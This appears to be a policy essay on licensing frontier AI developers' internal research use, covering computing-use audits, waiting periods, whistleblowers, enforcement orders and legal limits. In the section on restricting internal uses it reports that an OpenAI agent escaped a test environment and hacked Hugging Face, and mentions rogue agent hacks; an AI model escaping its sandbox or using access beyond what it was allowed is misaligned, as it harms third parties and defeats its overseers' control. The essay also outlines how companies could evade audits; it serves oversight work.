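On 17 September, Anthropic proposed measures of how much of the research AI does, how agents are overseen and how computing power is divided, and published its own current figures. It wants its embedded evaluators to monitor such measures.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern behind the measure of oversight. A person gives an agent a task, the agent delegates dozens of smaller tasks to other agents, and AI may gradually go from collaborating with researchers to setting the direction of their research.

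None of the three measures would show a jump directly. A new model might be 8 points stronger on the day staff get it, but AI's share of research would rise only as staff learned to trust the model with more work. The share could also rise without a jump, if staff became more comfortable with an old model. The measures could still help officials decide how urgently to investigate a new model.

Computing power has an advantage over the other two, since Anthropic considers it among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Chips are physical objects that run for a measurable number of hours, whereas deciding whether a person or a model led a project takes judgement.

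### Records of computing use

Dean and Larsen set out how a company could account for those hours. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, when it ran and what type of chip it used. When staff use a model internally, the log also identifies the model and links to any research jobs it launched.
2. A mixture of AI tools and people sorts the jobs into capability research and other work. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
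3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

A jump would show up in these logs as an unfamiliar model taking over more and more research jobs. Officials would then know which model to ask about, though the logs wouldn't show how capable it was. The links between jobs are especially useful for a licence that covers research use, because an auditor could trace an experiment back to the model that launched it.

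Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies using unaudited chips or misclassifying capability research, either of which a company could do without outright lying. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

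If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, its importance depends on whether the law caps capability research. In the example of an unrestricted company, capability research takes 64% of the total, so a further 6% would increase that research by less than a tenth. Under a 15% cap, the same amount would let the company do 40% more capability research than the law allowed.

### Checking a waiting period

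A waiting period is harder to check, because the permitted amount of research use is zero. Lifland lists what auditors would have to establish:

- No internal job is running a restricted model.
- The company has correctly separated its internal jobs from those of customers.
- Nobody is using the public version for AI research and bringing the results back into the company.
- The company isn't using another developer's model for the same purpose.
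- The records include all of the company's chips.

A company could get around the rule with a small amount of hidden computing power, because a model generally needs far less to design an experiment than to run it. The company could run the restricted model on hidden chips, then run the model's experiments openly and record them as the work of an older model. Auditors would do better to check where large experiments came from than to rely only on finding every chip. They could ask staff to produce the conversation or code that led to a randomly chosen experiment, and a cheating company would have to invent a convincing history for each one.

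The form of the restriction affects what auditors can prove from the records. Under a deployment lag, auditors can compare the date of a checkpoint with the date staff used it. elifland and romeo also consider a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research. Checking a freeze would take reliable test scores as well as computing records.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can know about a jump before any report or audit. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who raised one. According to Kwon and Casper, California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who noticed that a new model could run a whole project alone might not be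 covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's act.

Employees also have to recognise that what they have seen matters legally, and then risk their careers to report it. A clear licensing rule would help them recognise a violation. It is hard to judge whether a model has become dangerously capable, but anyone on the team can tell whether colleagues are using a version that isn't on the approved list.

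In November, people told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials might not otherwise have learned how strong those models were, but an authority would need dates and test results to decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

Automation could weaken whistleblowing when it matters most, because a laboratory that needs fewer researchers will also have fewer witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does is about 64% if 50 people know, but 18% if only ten do. These percentages are invented, and in reality colleagues influence each other, but the chance of a report would still tend to fall with fewer witnesses. The law should therefore also protect contractors, data-centre staff and embedded evaluators.

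### A jump on day 1

Suppose a developer finishes a checkpoint on day 1 that scores 8 points above the last version officials reviewed, and staff start using it for research that day. The company hides nothing. Embedded evaluators must alert officials within a week. Each computing disclosure covers two weeks, and the audit takes another ten days. A new quarter has just started, and the company files its quarterly summary on the last day of the quarter.

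For the incident report, suppose the model causes a reportable incident on day 30 and the company takes 60 days to notice, similar to the delay with the police tip. The table shows how much time horizons would grow while officials waited, based on METR's trend.

| Source | When officials hear | Growth by then | What they learn | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on first internal use (proposed) | Day 1 | None | Test results and planned uses | Whether the model counts as substantially more capable |
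| Embedded evaluator | By day 7 | Under 1.1 times | Test results, logs and staff's own views | Access, unless the law guarantees it |
| Audited computing records | Day 24 | 1.2 times | Which model is running and what work it does | The original logs |
| Quarterly summary | Day 90 | 1.8 times | The company's account of the risk | Nearly everything |
| Incident report | Day 93 in New York, day 105 in California | 1.8 to 1.9 times | What went wrong | How hard it looks for incidents |
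| Whistleblower | Any day, or never | Unknown | Whatever one person knows | The number of people who know |

If the waiting period is 60 days and a full evaluation takes four weeks, officials have to hear about the jump by day 32 to finish testing before the wait ends. An alert on day 7 would leave them 25 days after the evaluation to make a decision, while the computing records would leave only eight. The quarterly summary would arrive a month after the wait had ended, and well after day 43, when Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview.

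A dishonest developer would skip the report on first use, write a reassuring summary, and perhaps show evaluators a weaker version. The computing logs would then become more important, because the hidden model would still use computing power. Evaluators with live access to the logs wouldn't need to wait for the two-weekly audit. They could get an automatic alert whenever an unlisted model had run more than a small number of research jobs, then test that exact version with the tools staff were using. The alert would cost little to run, but someone would still have to check that the company hadn't given the new model an old model's name.

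## Deciding what the authority can do when a model exceeds its licence

Suppose a licence allows a gain of 5 points on the capability index. On day 24, audited computing records show that staff have been using a version 8 points above the approved one since day 1. In that time the model has designed hundreds of experiments, written training code and produced practice tasks for its successor. The authority has to stop the violation and decide what to do about the work the model has already produced.

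### Restricting internal uses

The mildest order bars the version from particular work, such as AI research, but still allows its use for office tasks or security. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction on itself in summer 2026, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume.

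Officials could suspend staff use of the model, which would stop new experiments without affecting customers. But training could still make the model more capable, and staff would keep everything it had already produced for them.

### Suspending training

A suspension stops gains from further training. If officials had halted training of the report's example model on day 60, it would have stayed 10 points above the approved version instead of reaching 20. But staff could still use the day-60 checkpoint, so the order would also need to restrict its use.

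Halting one training run also lets most of a company's research continue. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both pauses were voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave under an order it opposed.

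A suspension frees chips that the developer can use to run experiments for its next model. Unless the suspension order also covers those experiments, it may do little to slow the developer.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

An order to return to the approved version takes the stronger one out of use. The developer must still have the old weights, so the licence should require it to keep them. Much of what the stronger version produced will remain:

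- **Training data.** The developer can delete it if its records show which model made it. Otherwise it could train the older version on the data and recover part of the gain.
- **Code.** Engineers can remove it, but if they have read it, their replacement will probably use the same ideas.
- **Research results.** Nobody can unlearn that a training method works.

The first kind of order has a precedent. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete algorithms it had developed from users' photos. An AI authority could likewise order a developer to delete any successor trained on the stronger version's data.

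When a developer has used the version to get research results, officials can take away only the time the developer gained. If the version made research 1.4 times as fast, 24 days of use produced about ten extra days of work. A ten-day halt to all capability research would roughly cancel that lead, although the developer would still know the results.

### Securing the weights

Officials could order the developer to move the weights to isolated storage, limit who can open them and log every access. This makes theft and unrecorded use harder, but it can't recover a copy already stolen. The order is severe if it locks a company out of its own model, but officials should often give it first because it preserves the evidence and can be reversed.

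Deleting the weights would destroy the version that testers need to examine, and a developer that kept its code and data could train a similar model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a permanent security duty that covers the whole development environment and insider threats. Officials would then need emergency orders less often.

### Fining the company

A fine doesn't stop the model from running. It works only if the company expects to lose more from a violation than it gains. The size of the fine therefore has to reflect the chance of getting caught:

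smallest deterrent fine = gain from the violation ÷ chance of detection

If a violation is worth $100 million to a developer and officials catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum EU fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. The maximum for withholding information or refusing access to a model is only 1% or €7.5 million, so a developer with something serious to hide might prefer to refuse.

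The bill that Senator Warner tried to pass in September would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, a violation lasting 24 days would cost $6 million, which a developer with $1 billion a month in profit would earn in just over four hours.

Anthropic wants penalties to rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue. A developer that keeps its best models internal may have less revenue, so lawmakers could base the fine on revenue or research spending, whichever is higher.

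### Withdrawing the licence

Withdrawing a developer's licence stops everything that needs approval, but the company still has its weights, its staff and their knowledge. Its duty to protect the weights should therefore continue after the licence ends.

If the authority withdraws approval for the whole company, customers also lose models that complied with the rules. Officials may hesitate to cut off hospitals and banks in this way, and developers know it. A threat to withdraw approval for one model, or only for research use, is easier to believe. The authority could reserve company-wide withdrawal for deliberate deception.

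The EU's strongest powers are poorly suited to internal models. Christoph explains that the AI Office can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. A developer can't withdraw or recall a model it never sold. Officials could still require the developer to reduce the risk if the AI Act covers the model.

The AI Office may soon have to settle that point. After the summer's incidents, it decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the act applies.

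### When the authority misses its deadline

The law also has to specify what happens if the authority doesn't decide in time. The example model gains a point every three days during reinforcement learning. On day 48 the developer submits a version 6 points above the approved one, and the authority has 30 days to decide. On day 78 the authority still hasn't decided, and the version in training is now 16 points above the approved one.

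| | Automatic approval | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may use, if approval covers one version | The day-48 version, 6 points higher | The old approved version |
| Staff may use, if approval covers the whole model | The newest version, 16 points higher | The old approved version |
| Effect of a shortage of testers | Untested versions enter use | Safe versions wait |
| Who can exploit delay | The developer | Officials |

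Automatic approval gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly and send testers more documents than they can read. Pausing the deadline while officials wait for answers would help, but then the two sides would argue about whether each answer was complete. If approval extends to later versions, the developer also gets 10 points that nobody has reviewed.

Under automatic refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing, without giving reasons that a court could examine.

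The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If one version in a hundred is dangerous, automatic refusal is better whenever using the dangerous version would do more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. That is plausible for AI research, where a flawed model can shape its successor and officials can't undo the results, but much less plausible for drafting office documents. A law could therefore use automatic refusal for research and automatic approval for low-risk uses, much as the EU does for different classes of microbe.

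OpenAI has adopted a version of automatic refusal for some of its own work. TechSpot reports that the activity has to pause if staff can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If an authority had weeks to decide, there would need to be more safeguards against abuse. The law could require the authority to publish its reasons for missing a deadline and let the developer ask a court to set a final date.

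Congress would need to write a separate rule for renewals. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies for renewal on time generally keeps its existing licence until the agency decides. Without a different rule, the 180-day specimen licence could remain in force for much longer, along with limits that officials had meant to revisit.

Under Anthropic's framework, officials could impose a temporary order if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but the order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This protects developers from arbitrary orders, but if the court took too long to rule, the developer could proceed as if the model had been approved.

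### Free speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge any of these powers in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such challenges might go, mainly for rules on training and release.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment's protection of speech extends to software. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss with each other, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that no human reads. To be safe, they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection.

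If AI counts as speech, a licence to release a model would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needs permission before speaking. Courts can accept this if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides access to a court, and makes the government justify a refusal. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content, doesn't need these safeguards.

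Automatic refusal would be hard to reconcile with requiring the government to decide promptly and bear the burden of proof, at least if the company could be left waiting indefinitely. A limit on internal use should be easier to defend than a limit on release, because it doesn't stop the company from saying anything to the public.

Orders about research results are much riskier. If officials forbade staff to publish a training method that the model had discovered, a court would probably treat this as a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed related material. Research results are the product of a violation that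 officials would find hardest to undo, and the Constitution also protects them most strongly. A ban on using the method to train a successor would probably have a better chance in court, because it would regulate conduct.

### Authority and procedure

Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked such permission to make power plants shift to other energy sources. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

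Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a major question, and they find that no existing agency has the necessary authority. They doubt that the Defense Production Act could provide it, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict a technology. A licensing statute wouldn't have to describe every order in advance, but it would be safer for it to name training and internal research. A statute that mentioned only "deployment" would invite a challenge the first time officials suspended either.

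Procedure is the other obstacle. A significant new rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in final review, for a total of 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. If the agency wants to ask the same questions of ten or more companies or people, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268 once the final 60-day review is included. On METR's trend, models' time horizons would grow about 3.7-fold in 208 days and 5.4-fold in 268.

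These delays affect changes to general rules, not individual licensing decisions. They would matter most when a test stopped being useful or developers found a new way to improve models. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. One court blocked a mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because it found that the government had used the exception improperly. Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the law. Congress could also let officials update tests through the conditions of each licence.

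### Capture by the leading companies

People often suspect that large companies support licensing because they can afford to comply and their challengers can't. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime.

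Liability does not give an agency power over who may compete, and it can work alongside a licence. But it mostly applies after someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause. A capability jump inside a developer may have no victims until the model or its successor causes serious harm, and the damage could then exceed what the company can pay.

In a reply archived by The Code, Anthropic points out that California's law exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, and says its preferred rules would slow the leaders while leaving challengers free to catch up. This is a fair answer to the charge of shutting out rivals, though Anthropic is an interested party. It doesn't address the risk that leading companies will design the tests and employ the testers.

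In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concentrates on that risk. He says he often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an outside evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He thinks bank supervision works because the threat of heavy government fines backs it up.

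Karpf's argument supports giving the authority more power, so it counts against self-regulation more than against licensing. Anthropic itself suggests protections including random assignment of evaluators to companies, pooled funding and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer. None of these closes the pay gap, because closing it would require public salaries far above the usual scale.

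### Political leverage

An authority that can stop a company's research can also use that power to make demands unrelated to safety. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's registry of algorithms began as a light requirement, but officials started withholding approval until they were satisfied with models' ideology as well as their safety. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department.

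Making testing voluntary doesn't remove the government's leverage if companies are afraid to refuse, as the US review in 2026 showed. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* describes an alternative from Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. Under his proposal, government-certified private auditors would check each company against its own safety framework. Officials would be less directly involved with individual models, but companies would still write the standards they are checked against.

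Anthropic's framework would limit officials more directly. They could act only on listed violations, would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and would normally need a court to impose a penalty. Limits based on capability scores and security also give officials less excuse to judge a model's opinions.

Secrecy around internal models makes abuse easier. A government could quietly offer to approve research use in return for early military access to a model the public has never heard of. Requiring officials to publish every decision and its reasons, with technical details removed, would make such a bargain harder to hide.

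### Too few experts

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began in August. If a review team needs five people, the unit could form seven teams, leaving one person to write rules and handle court cases. Monthly reviews of five developers would need about eight teams. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 staff by 2030.

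Pre-authorised limits would reduce the number of reviews, and a levy on developers could pay for more testers, but neither would produce experienced staff quickly. Lawmakers should therefore be careful about when automatic refusal takes effect. If it begins before the authority has enough staff, most delays will be unrelated to danger, and developers will have a strong case for abolishing the rule.

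### Developers in other countries

A licence binds only companies under the government's jurisdiction, so an order to stop may let a developer abroad take the lead. Anthropic cited a similar concern in February 2026, when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It pointed to what might happen if one developer paused while others carried on (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some training that summer, so competition doesn't rule out short pauses.

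The objection is strongest against long or industry-wide refusals. A developer that has one model suspended for 30 days loses a 1.2-fold gain in time horizon on METR's trend, and less if other research continues. An order to secure the weights may even protect a country's lead by making it harder for a foreign rival to steal a model instead of building one.

In the longer term, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. Until they agree, a country could require foreign developers that sell there to show that their internal research met limits equivalent to its own. The rule would not apply to foreign developers that never sell there, and officials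 would struggle to check the evidence that the others provide.
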